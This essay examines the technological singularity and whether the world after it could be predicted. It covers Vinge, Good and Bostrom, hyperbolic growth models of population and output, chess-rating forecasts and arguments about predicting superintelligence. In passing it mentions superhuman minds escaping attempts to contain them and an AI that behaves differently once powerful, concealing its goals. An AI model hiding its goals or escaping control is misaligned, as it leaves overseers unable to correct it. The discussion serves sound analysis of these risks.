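# Predicting the Effects of a Technological Singularity

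## What is a technological singularity, and why is it called a horizon?

A technological singularity is a supposed turning point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive technological progress. Most accounts place that intelligence in machines, though some writers expect it from enhanced human brains or from people and computers working very closely together. Progress is then supposed to speed up sharply and become impossible for people to predict. Some writers define the singularity by that unpredictability and call it a horizon in time because, in their view, nobody living before it can forecast anything after it.

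Whether they are right is a separate question from whether a singularity will happen. People confuse the two because the word "singularity" has come to cover claims about speed, minds and knowledge. The word's history explains much of this confusion.

### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The best-known early use of the word in this sense is Stanislaw Ulam's paraphrase of a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann, one of the leading mathematicians of the twentieth century. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir written after von Neumann died in February 1957, Ulam (1958) recalled that they discussed the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam's one-sentence account includes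 no date, mechanism or machine smarter than a person, and it leaves unclear which of the two men chose the word.

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Researchers still use the argument, but they now distinguish versions of it by what AI improves. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a case in which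 AI improves only AI software, one in which it also improves chip technology, and one in which it also increases chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it requires only training new models, whereas increasing chip production requires building new factories.

Good was confident that the first ultraintelligent machine would have an enormous effect, but he did not claim to know whether the effect would be beneficial or harmful, or how later machines would work. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of today's leading AI systems, but he declined to speculate about the machines it would go on to design: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Starting from a published estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, he suggested that the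 first machine would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, though he added that the value could be positive or negative. The machine might give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make the human race redundant.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the technological singularity and tied it to prediction. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the term on a scientific panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine Omni as his first attempt at the subject in print. He wrote there that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then go through a change as "impenetrable" as the twisted space-time inside a black hole. As evidence,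 he said that science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, they needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough that the world stayed intelligible.

Ten years later, Vinge expanded the short piece into a full argument for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection. People can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. He argued that minds running those simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between people and the lower animals. Such minds could come from computers, networks, close human-computer interfaces or improved human biology. Based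 on the trend in computer hardware, he said he would be surprised if such minds emerged before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. In his view, Good had foreseen the runaway growth of machine intelligence but not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also did not think speed was the main difficulty. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of it would add up to any human insight.

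Two phrases from Vinge's essay have shaped the discussion ever since. He described the singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded", and reported that writers of hard science fiction, the kind that tries to stay true to science, had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Their difficulty is weaker evidence about forecasting in general than it sounds, because a novelist has to supply what particular characters say and do, and someone can fail at that while knowing a fair amount about the characters' world. Vinge himself expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution, competition between states and firms to defeat any ban, and attempts to lock up a superhuman mind to fail. He even expected the new world to keep niches for machines of merely human ability.

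### One word, several claims

By the late 1990s, people often used the word "singularity" to mean different things. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three claims. Verticality is the claim that technological progress becomes so fast that its curve looks almost vertical. Superintelligence is the claim that minds emerge that far exceed the best human minds in nearly every field. Unpredictability is the claim that people can predict almost nothing beyond some point. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which of them belonged to the definition. If progress went vertical and superintelligence arrived, but the results turned out to be foreseeable, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or one that Vinge had misdescribed.

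Verticality and Superintelligence can both hold while Unpredictability fails. Verticality concerns the rate of change, and Superintelligence concerns which minds exist. Unpredictability concerns what an observer can know, which neither fast change nor clever minds settle by themselves. Suppose that a superintelligence appears, that technology advances by a century's worth in a year, and that the people who built the machine know its goals. According to an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, anyone who can predict a superintelligence's goals can predict that it will probably achieve them, even without knowing how. Bostrom's example was a machine whose sole purpose is to turn matter into park benches. Nobody today could predict its manufacturing methods, but anybody who knew its purpose could predict the benches. The example makes the large assumption that people can find out the machine's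 goals, but this only has to be possible for the first two claims to hold without the third.

There could also be Unpredictability without superintelligence. Looking back in 2001, Vinge read von Neumann as saying that technological progress alone could lead to an unknowable situation.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher, classified the meanings of "singularity" differently at about the same time. In one version, transcension, people change into something more than human and unknowable to those who came before. In another, the inflexion point, an S-shaped curve of progress reaches its steepest stretch and starts to level off. The most relevant version here is the prediction horizon, the date after which observers can no longer predict or understand much of what is going on. Transcension worried Sandberg most because discussions of it so often ended with the claim that nothing could be said about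 the world afterwards. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) expanded the list to nine meanings, including progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, which few people if any find plausible. Sandberg still saw the main groups that Bostrom had noted among the nine: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence.

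Of these divisions, the one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, shows most clearly that the meanings conflict. Yudkowsky (2007) described three schools, each with a core claim and a stronger one. The core claim of the Accelerating Change school is that new technology speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. The core claim of the Event Horizon school, which Yudkowsky credits to Vinge, is that because human brains have produced all progress so far, smarter minds will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future is absolutely unpredictable, since knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least that smart. The Intelligence Explosion school comes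 from Good, and its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

Yudkowsky observed that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending today's trend in computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both of the other schools. The Event Horizon school objects that humans can't predict what a smarter mind will do, and the Intelligence Explosion school objects that progress will by then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. "The singularity" can therefore mean either a future whose milestones people can date in advance or one they can't predict at all.

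People still confuse these meanings of "singularity". In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and described the transition as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. He was talking about acceleration, but someone who associates the word with Vinge's wall will think he meant a limit on what we can know about the future.

### The borrowed physics

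In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) held that all careful accounts of the singularity include superintelligence, acceleration and a discontinuity. He explained the discontinuity by comparing it to the point at the center of a black hole, where density and the curvature of space-time become infinite or meaningless. He then compared it to the event horizon around that point, which nobody outside can see past. These are different places with different properties, but people who use the popular metaphor regularly confuse them. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2014) objected to this in *What is a singularity?*, pointing out that the word comes from mathematics and that a black hole has no singularity at its horizon.

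In mathematics, a singularity is roughly a point at which a function is undefined or behaves badly. Ulam's phrase "essential singularity" is a technical term for an especially severe kind, and Hossenfelder takes it in that sense. Her example is the function exp(−1/x) at x = 0. As x shrinks toward zero from the positive side, the function falls from about 0.00005 at x = 0.1 to about two billionths at x = 0.05, and the function and all its derivatives (its slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on) approach zero. An observer who reached zero with perfect knowledge of this trend would forecast a flat line forever. But just past zero, at x = −0.1, the function is about 22,000. The observer would have had no warning of this from the trend, although the formula was simple and known throughout.

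This fits a remark on the next page of Ulam's memoir, that von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history shaped his view of coming events by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function from a region where its values are known into one where they are not, and it cannot pass straight through an essential singularity. Together, the two remarks describe a failure of extrapolation, which is forecasting by continuing a past trend without a model of its causes. They do not show that every other kind of forecast fails, since anyone with the formula in the example could have computed the values beyond the singularity.

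In Einstein's theory of gravity, a singularity is a place where paths through space-time end and the equations cannot be continued. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, quotes Stephen Hawking's statement that the laws of science and people's ability to predict the future would break down at this point. Physicists mostly see this breakdown as a flaw in the theory. According to Hossenfelder, they widely believe that real black holes contain no such singularity and that a quantum theory of gravity will remove it.

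An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole that outside observers cannot see past. They can still tell how massive the black hole is from its pull on nearby stars. Nothing special happens to a traveler who crosses the horizon and looks around inside, except that the traveler can never get back out.

The two images imply different limits on forecasting. On the singularity reading, the models stop working for everyone until somebody finds better ones. On the horizon reading, the limit depends on the observer's position and methods. The second reading is the useful one for discussing prediction, and it gives an exact sense to the term "prediction horizon", which is the point past which a given observer with given methods can no longer forecast better than chance. Weather forecasters have such a horizon, and it moves forward with them. They cannot say whether it will rain on a particular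 afternoon two months away, but they can when that afternoon is two days away. Vinge's wall, by contrast, is supposed to stay fixed at one event and not recede as people approach it.

Vinge used both images. Brand quotes a line from Vinge's fiction that calls the singularity "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", followed by the claim that those new models are beyond human intelligence. A physicist would say the first part about any theory that has reached its limits, and history has many such cases. Only the claim about human intelligence implies that people can't predict what lies beyond the singularity, and it needs a separate argument.

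### What counts as a prediction

A prediction here means a set of probabilities that does better than an even spread over the possible outcomes. It can be useful without being certain. Nobody could be certain who would win the American presidential election of 1996, but anyone who followed the polls had good reason to think Bill Clinton much more likely to win than Bob Dole. Given four possible outcomes and no information, a forecaster can only assign 25 percent to each, but a forecaster with some knowledge can improve on that. The possible outcomes have to be fixed before making a prediction, because dividing "survival" into ten kinds gives a different even spread from counting only "extinction" and "survival".

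One of the two standard ways to check a forecaster's performance is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, about 70 in a hundred of them happen. Calibration alone is little evidence of skill, since a person who knows only that it rains on a third of days can say "33 percent" every morning and be well calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

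The Brier score also rewards forecasters for committing themselves. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70 percent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50 percent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25 each time, so a forecaster has to average below 0.25 to do better than that.

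If 70 percent of a large set of events occur, a forecaster who says 70 percent for each averages 0.21, a little better than the even spread. A forecaster who says 90 percent for each averages exactly 0.25, with 0.007 coming from the events that occur and 0.243 from the rest. That is no better than the even spread, because the overconfidence cancels the benefit of knowing which outcome is more likely.

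Von Neumann's record, as Ulam tells it, shows how this works on real judgments. Most of his guesses about the political events leading to the Second World War, and about military events during it, were "amazingly correct". After the war he thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but none came. Ulam suspected that he saw historical events too exclusively in rational terms, perhaps under the influence of game theory. The memoir gives no percentages, but if von Neumann had put the calamity at 90 percent, the penalty for that miss would have been 0.81, as much as for 81 correct forecasts made with the same confidence. A single miss doesn't show that a forecaster is bad, because one in ten forecasts made at 90 percent should fail. Scores are meaningful only over many questions, and a singularity would be one event. Nobody can score forecasts of what lies beyond it until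 it has happened. Until then, the evidence has to come from arguments about what forecasters could know and from their record on questions whose answers are already known.

### Strong and weak unpredictability

Two versions of the horizon claim need separate tests. Strong unpredictability is the claim that people can know nothing useful beforehand about the world after a singularity. It means that, on any question that matters about that world, no one forecasting before the singularity could have good grounds for thinking one answer more likely than another. The claim covers what people could find out as well as what they already know, so a single well-grounded exception refutes it.

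Weak unpredictability is the claim that the world after a singularity is harder to understand beforehand than earlier technological change was. Testing this claim requires a baseline, such as how well people in 1900 predicted the effects of electricity and cars on cities. One successful forecast would not refute it, and bad forecasts could establish it only if they were worse than past ones.

Radical change and unpredictability are easy to confuse because a person can be confident that a change will be enormous and have no idea what it will consist of. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* argues that it is reasonable to expect superintelligent beings to have ideas beyond present human conception, but impossible to say which ideas. That position is coherent, but it is a consequential forecast, so it is inconsistent with strong unpredictability. If people can't know anything useful about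 what comes after the singularity, they can't know that it will be strange or that humans will have stopped mattering.

Vinge's statements support both the strong claim and the weak one. In a 1995 Wired interview (preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database), he made the strong claim, saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". But in the same answer he said that smarter machines would mean the end of the human era, and that the closest analogy was the rise of the human race among the animals. His 1993 essay proposes that the best guesses about the world after the singularity will come from thinking about what a superior mind would be like, which implies that some guesses are better than others. When critics pressed him in 1998, he settled for "qualitatively less understandable", which is much closer to the weak claim.

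## What does it show when a growth curve runs to infinity?

Some curves fitted to human history have a singularity in the mathematical sense, because they rise to infinity on a calculable date. If history follows such a curve, that date looks like Vinge's wall, and the evidence for it is data rather than the difficulties of novelists. The best-known example is a formula for world population that *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted to about two thousand years of estimates. The formula reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed without the population becoming infinite.

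### Why some growth reaches infinity and some does not

Exponential growth never reaches infinity. A population that grows in proportion to its size N follows the equation

dN/dt = aN

where dN/dt is the number of people added per year and a is a fixed growth rate. At 2 percent a year the population doubles about every 35 years, whether it starts at a thousand or a billion. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many doublings, and at 35 years each they would take forever.

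Now suppose that the growth rate itself rises with the size of the population:

dN/dt = cN^(1+p), with p greater than 0

Dividing both sides by N^(1+p) and integrating gives

1/N^p = pc(t₀ − t)

The left side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a definite time t₀. As it approaches zero, N grows without bound. When p is 1, the curve is a hyperbola, and each doubling takes half the remaining time. Growth from 1 billion to 2 billion might take 100 years, the next doubling 50 years and the one after that 25. The series 100 + 50 + 25 + … adds up to 200, so infinitely many doublings occur within 200 years. A smaller p delays the time when N becomes infinite but does not prevent it. A population that now grows by 2 percent a year reaches infinity in 50 years if p is 1 and in 500 years if p is 0.1.

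Most biologists would expect a population's growth rate to fall as it gets larger, because its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people differ because they communicate. They can form coalitions until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature, so more people may mean better protection and faster growth. Hart (2026) makes the same contrast in *News just in* with bacteria, which double every few hours while their food lasts but cannot invent anything.

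### The formula against the actual population

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to their own day, and chose the constants that fitted them best:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

This corresponds to a p of about 1.01, so the number of people added each year was roughly proportional to the square of the population. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. The table compares the formula's predictions with the actual population in later years.

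| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 | 7 percent too low |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.3 | 5 percent too low |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.2 | 11 percent too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 times too high |

Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula had the population doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

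The exact day was a joke, as 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The paper gives a margin of 5.5 years on either side of the fitted date, a range from 2021 to 2032, so one uneventful Friday within it is weak evidence against the formula. The population totals are much stronger evidence. Even with the date of infinite population moved to 2032 and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives 14.8 billion people for 2020, nearly twice the actual number.

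MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, reports that the paper became a sensation in newspapers and magazines around the world. Its subtitle made the prediction conditional, with population approaching infinity "if it grows as it has grown" for two millennia. The authors also ran the formula backward for fun and found that the first human, a lone "Adam", would have lived about 200 billion years ago, long before any astronomer's estimate of the start of the universe. They joked that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death", then proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady by cutting the average family to just above two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who meant it as a tongue-in-cheek argument for doing something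 about population growth. Rocha complains that Javier Birchenall misses the joke in a 2026 Science reflection on the formula's early successes and eventual failure.

### What broke the curve

The population growth rate began to fall long before the total left the curve. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that the rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. In the formula, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it should have climbed from 1.7 percent in 1968 to 14 percent in 2020. Because the actual rate was above the formula's when it began to fall, the total stayed close to the curve for another quarter of a century. *Papers on World Population* (Umpleby) lists a 1987 follow-up in Science titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), MacEachern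 says the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. The formula was slightly more accurate in 1990 than in 1960, even though the growth rate had peaked 22 years earlier.

The formula also describes only about three centuries of growth, not the two thousand years it was supposed to cover. If growth is hyperbolic, a graph of 1/N against time, where N is the population, is a straight line that falls to zero. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) plotted current data this way and found that they follow a line toward an infinite population in 2030 only from about 1700 to 2000. Before 1700 the line was about a quarter as steep, and after 2000 the data points bend away from zero. He attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and the massive use of fossil fuels.

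Yakovenko explains the end of hyperbolic growth by the length of a human life. On a hyperbola, the time a population needs to grow by a given proportion falls in step with the time left before the curve reaches infinity, and he argues that it cannot fall much below a lifetime. This fits the facts loosely, since the population on his own corrected curve never grows faster than about 1.6 percent a year, well below the 2.1 percent of 1968. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen gave Gibbs a more direct explanation, that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The birth figures support Cohen. According to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990 and close to the family size that the peoplo-stat was supposed to enforce.

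Yakovenko replaced the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that the population had already reached about 8.3 billion by October 2026. Yakovenko's peak looks too low, even though he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than the UN's. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) put the chance of a peak within this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier, because births had fallen fast in populous countries. The UN's forecasts have changed a good deal, but in response to evidence about births, which neither hyperbola includes.

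### What follows from an infinity

Since no population can be infinite, the formula had to fail before November 2026. The infinity gives a latest possible date for that failure, but not the actual date or a picture of the world afterward. A reader in 1960 could have narrowed the date. Few countries have ever kept up growth of 4 percent a year through births alone, and the formula requires that rate for the whole world by 2002, so the curve would probably break a quarter of a century before it reached infinity.

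Roodman quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who hold that singularities in a model do not exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". The population case partly supports their view, since growth did change fundamentally, but the change began 58 years before the predicted date and happened gradually. Famine, war or compulsory birth control would also have stopped the growth, and each would have left a very different world. The formula gave no reason to expect one of these outcomes over another.

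The date 13 November 2026 was a prediction horizon for anyone who relied on the formula alone, but not for demographers who followed births and deaths. In 2020 they could forecast the population of 2027 quite well, because most of the people who would be alive in 2027 had already been born. Rocha goes too far in concluding from the paper that forecasts from past data will fail in complex systems because such systems adapt and regulate themselves. Demographers also forecast from past data, but they use data on the causes of growth, while von Foerster's formula used only the totals. The formula's failure counts against extrapolation but does not establish strong unpredictability.

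### The same shape in economic output

Economic output is a harder test, because its growth has not slowed as much as population growth and because there is a theory of why it should accelerate. Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series runs from 1.6 billion dollars in 10,000 BCE, when an estimated 4 million people lived on 400 dollars a year each, to 73.6 trillion in 2019. He fitted a model in which growth can speed up as output rises, with random shocks to represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and simulated 10,000 histories. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When he ran the model forward from 2019, practically all of the simulated futures reached infinity, in a median year of 2047.

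In a simple example of the model's theory, an economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. If the first three double, output doubles, as if there were a second copy of the economy. If technology doubles as well, output quadruples. The economy then invests four times as much, which triples every input in the next generation and multiplies output by nine, from 4 to 36. Growth keeps accelerating because a new idea, unlike a new machine, can be used everywhere at once. Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy does.

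Roodman gives a 95 percent range of 16 years on either side of 2047. Like von Foerster's 5.5 years, that range assumes that the curve has the right shape, which Roodman's own checks cast doubt on. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also unusually high given the earlier data, and all four values since 1990 were unusually low. If the model were right, the high and low values would be scattered at random. How well a hyperbolic curve fits also depends on where the data end. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports hyperbolic growth in output per person above subsistence from the year 1 to 1973, before most of the recent slowdown.

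The slowdown may have the same cause as the break in population. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that world output accelerated over 10,000 years, while income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. The critique *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that plausible models allow for new ideas getting harder to find, so even steady growth needs ever more people looking for them. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas and produced more output. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children.

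Roodman considers AI the most plausible way for the acceleration to resume. A richer economy can build more machines that do research, and these could replace the missing people in the loop. This argument is serious, but it depends on what such machines will be able to do, and twelve thousand years of output figures contain almost no evidence about that. We can't even tell from them whether output would rise or fall. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy took off in the same way and then collapsed.

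Roodman's latest version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), again finds an explosion "all but inevitable", with 2047 as the median year. It does not resolve the conflict between this result and a reasonable forecast, based on population trends and the state of the leading economies, that growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less. Within a few decades, people will be able to tell which forecast was closer.

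The growth curves people choose to plot are also a biased sample. In 1998 Alexander Chislenko, commenting on Vinge's singularity, observed that forecasters had watched population until its growth slowed, then energy consumption until that slowed, then expansion into space, and had finally turned to computer memory and speed. He thought it natural that people pay most attention to whatever is "just about to peak", since that is the hottest trend of the moment, and all of history then looks like preparation for it. As a result, people most often extrapolate curves that have already been rising fast for a long time. Chislenko's warning is a poor guide to timing, however, because computing power, the trend he expected people to lose interest in soon, kept growing enormously for more than a quarter of a century.

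## Can a lesser mind predict a greater one?

The failure of a growth curve counts against one method of forecasting, but Vinge meant that no method could predict what happens after the singularity. The usual argument for this is that predicting a mind smarter than your own would take a mind equally smart.

### The impossibility argument, step by step

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned this into a proof by contradiction. His claim is that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to reach its objectives, even with full knowledge of those objectives. The proof has four steps:

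1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as it is.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.

These statements cannot all be true, so Yampolskiy gives up the supposition.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI theory, applies the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play equally well by making them. Its programmers wanted it to play better than they could, so they had to accept that they could not predict its exact moves.

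The contradiction only arises if someone can predict every decision, so they could still predict most of them. Suppose a person correctly predicts 99 of every 100 moves that Deep Blue makes and gets the other one badly wrong. In games of about 40 moves, a player who relied on those predictions would blunder once every two or three games, and so would be weaker than Deep Blue, as the definition requires.

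The proof also doesn't rule out statistical predictions that are better than random, as Yampolskiy says explicitly, and such predictions can be useful. So even if every step holds, the proof does not establish strong unpredictability, the claim that people can know nothing useful beforehand.

The step from predicting decisions to making them is sound for a person who works unaided, but forecasters use tools. A forecaster with a second copy of a chess program, running on the same hardware with the same settings, could read the program's next move off the screen without knowing the rules of chess. A defender of the proof can answer that the forecaster and the copy together play as well as the program. That is true, but a superintelligence is defined as smarter than any person, not as smarter than groups of people with computers. The copy only helps in situations that the forecaster can reproduce,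 which include any chess position but only a small share of the situations that a system acting in the world will meet.

People can also make a master's decisions without a master's intelligence. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can play two grandmasters by mail, as White against one and Black against the other, by passing each one's moves on to the other. To exclude such cases, the proof has to be about a person who could work out the decisions by thinking. The person must also be able to do this in nearly every field, because matching a superintelligence in one field isn't enough for a contradiction. Arbital concedes that superhuman play may be impossible in a game so simple and closed that people already know the best moves. In noughts and crosses, a child can foresee that a superintelligence will block a row that is about to be completed, but this makes the child its equal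 only at that game.

A lesser mind can also predict something about an answer it couldn't produce, because recognising a good answer is often easier than finding one. For example, 8,051 is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order needs 23 divisions to find them, but can check 83 × 97 with a single multiplication. If the number is several hundred digits long, that person may be unable to find the factors, but a laptop can check them in an instant. The person cannot predict which digits a superintelligence will return, but can be confident that the factors will multiply to the right number. This doesn't help with answers that nobody knows how to check, such as a plan for running an economy.

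Yampolskiy also points to Rice's theorem, a related result in computer science. It means that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will show some particular behavior, such as producing a certain output. The theorem applies to unintelligent programs as well as highly intelligent ones, so it cannot show that greater minds are especially hard to predict. People can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they designed to make such proofs easy.

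People cannot exactly predict lesser minds either. Nobody can forecast a toddler's next ten sentences, for example. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) uses its title term to mean that people cannot hold all of an agent's possible strategies in their minds. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from the same entry about an AI that is less competent than a person overall but could still surprise people, because it searches among options they find hard to handle. If a "wall across the future" meant only that people cannot foresee exact actions, it would already exist without a singularity.

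### Foreseeing the result without the moves

Yampolskiy's own examples of unpredictable machines include Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-show program Watson and the game-playing program AlphaZero. Their developers did not know what each program would do on each turn. They could predict only that it would try to win, and Yampolskiy adds that it did win. People without superhuman skill therefore made a correct prediction about a system that had it.

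Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, based a general reply on this. He imagined Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell them apart by their moves. In any position, he would guess that either player would make the best move he himself could find. He still believes that Kasparov is better and therefore that Kasparov will probably win, a prediction that the result could contradict.

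The rating system that chess players use, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives numbers for this. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. When a player with a rating of 2,800 meets one with 800, D is 2,000, the power of ten is 10^(−5), and E is 1/1.00001, or about 0.99999. The last column of the table gives the average Brier score of someone who forecasts the winner from the ratings alone, in games without draws.

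| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Average Brier score of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.083 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.0098 |
| 2,000 | 0.99999 | 0.00001 |

The onlooker needs no chess skill for this, only the two ratings. Forecasting the moves is much harder. An onlooker who could guess half of the stronger player's moves would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of guessing 40 in a row. The figure of 0.99999 is somewhat doubtful, since players that far apart seldom meet in serious games and the formula is extrapolating. Over 100,000 games, the stronger player would probably lose more points to illness and power cuts than to the weaker player's skill. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the predicted. That may be right for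 moves, but the result of a contest clearly becomes less surprising as the gap between the players widens.

An onlooker's forecast of who will win a chess game does not come from combining forecasts of the individual moves. Arbital shows this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. On every turn, the onlooker assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to those probabilities. The onlooker's forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, although Deep Blue would easily beat the onlooker and RandomBlue would probably lose.

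A surprising move also means opposite things in the two games. When Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, it has calculated that the move is better than the one the onlooker thought best, so the onlooker should expect to lose sooner. When RandomBlue makes the same move, the move is probably bad. The onlooker can draw both conclusions because nobody can work through all the games that might follow from a position. The two forecasts differ because the onlooker knows how each program chooses its moves, which doesn't require being able to choose as well as Deep Blue.

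In Yudkowsky's everyday version, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is confident enough that they will reach the airport to accept the ride. For this he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the streets, but he doesn't need to know where in the city they started.

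Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* thought this was nothing special. One pointed out that a pinball ends up in the hole at the bottom of the machine whatever path it takes, and asked whether gravity is "such a genius". Another said all control systems work this way. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. These examples strengthen the reply by showing that such foresight is ordinary. The forecast about the driver does hold up better against obstacles, because a driver who finds a road closed will take another, while a pinball will come to rest somewhere else if the hole is covered.

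### When the result is out of reach too

Yudkowsky's reply requires that the forecaster know the agent's goal and that the agent have enough power to reach it. Both are easy to check in chess, where the rules define winning and past games show who is strong. Outside chess, the agent's goal is harder to establish than its power. Yampolskiy notes that in most real cases people may know a system's overall goal only in abstract terms, such as making the world better. A forecaster who knows only that can predict very little about the result, because people disagree about what a better world would contain.

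A forecaster can try to infer an agent's goal from its past behavior. If a short description fits the results of everything the agent has done so far, Arbital suggests treating it as a likely goal and expecting more results of that kind. This works well for a chess program after a few games, but less well for an agent that has reason to behave differently once it becomes powerful, because its earlier record would not reveal the difference. Arbital also imagines people finding a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. From its metal pipes and superconducting cables, they could guess that somebody designed it to move energy efficiently, but they still would not know whether it was dangerous to stand near.

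Knowing a superintelligence's goal doesn't tell us what it will do to reach it. Those steps matter more than the route of a car ride or the moves of a chess game, because they affect the world people live in. Yampolskiy points out that infinitely many paths lead to every desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are undesirable and unsafe. Someone who gave a superintelligence the goal of ending a disease might correctly predict that the disease would end, but miss everything else that mattered about the world afterwards.

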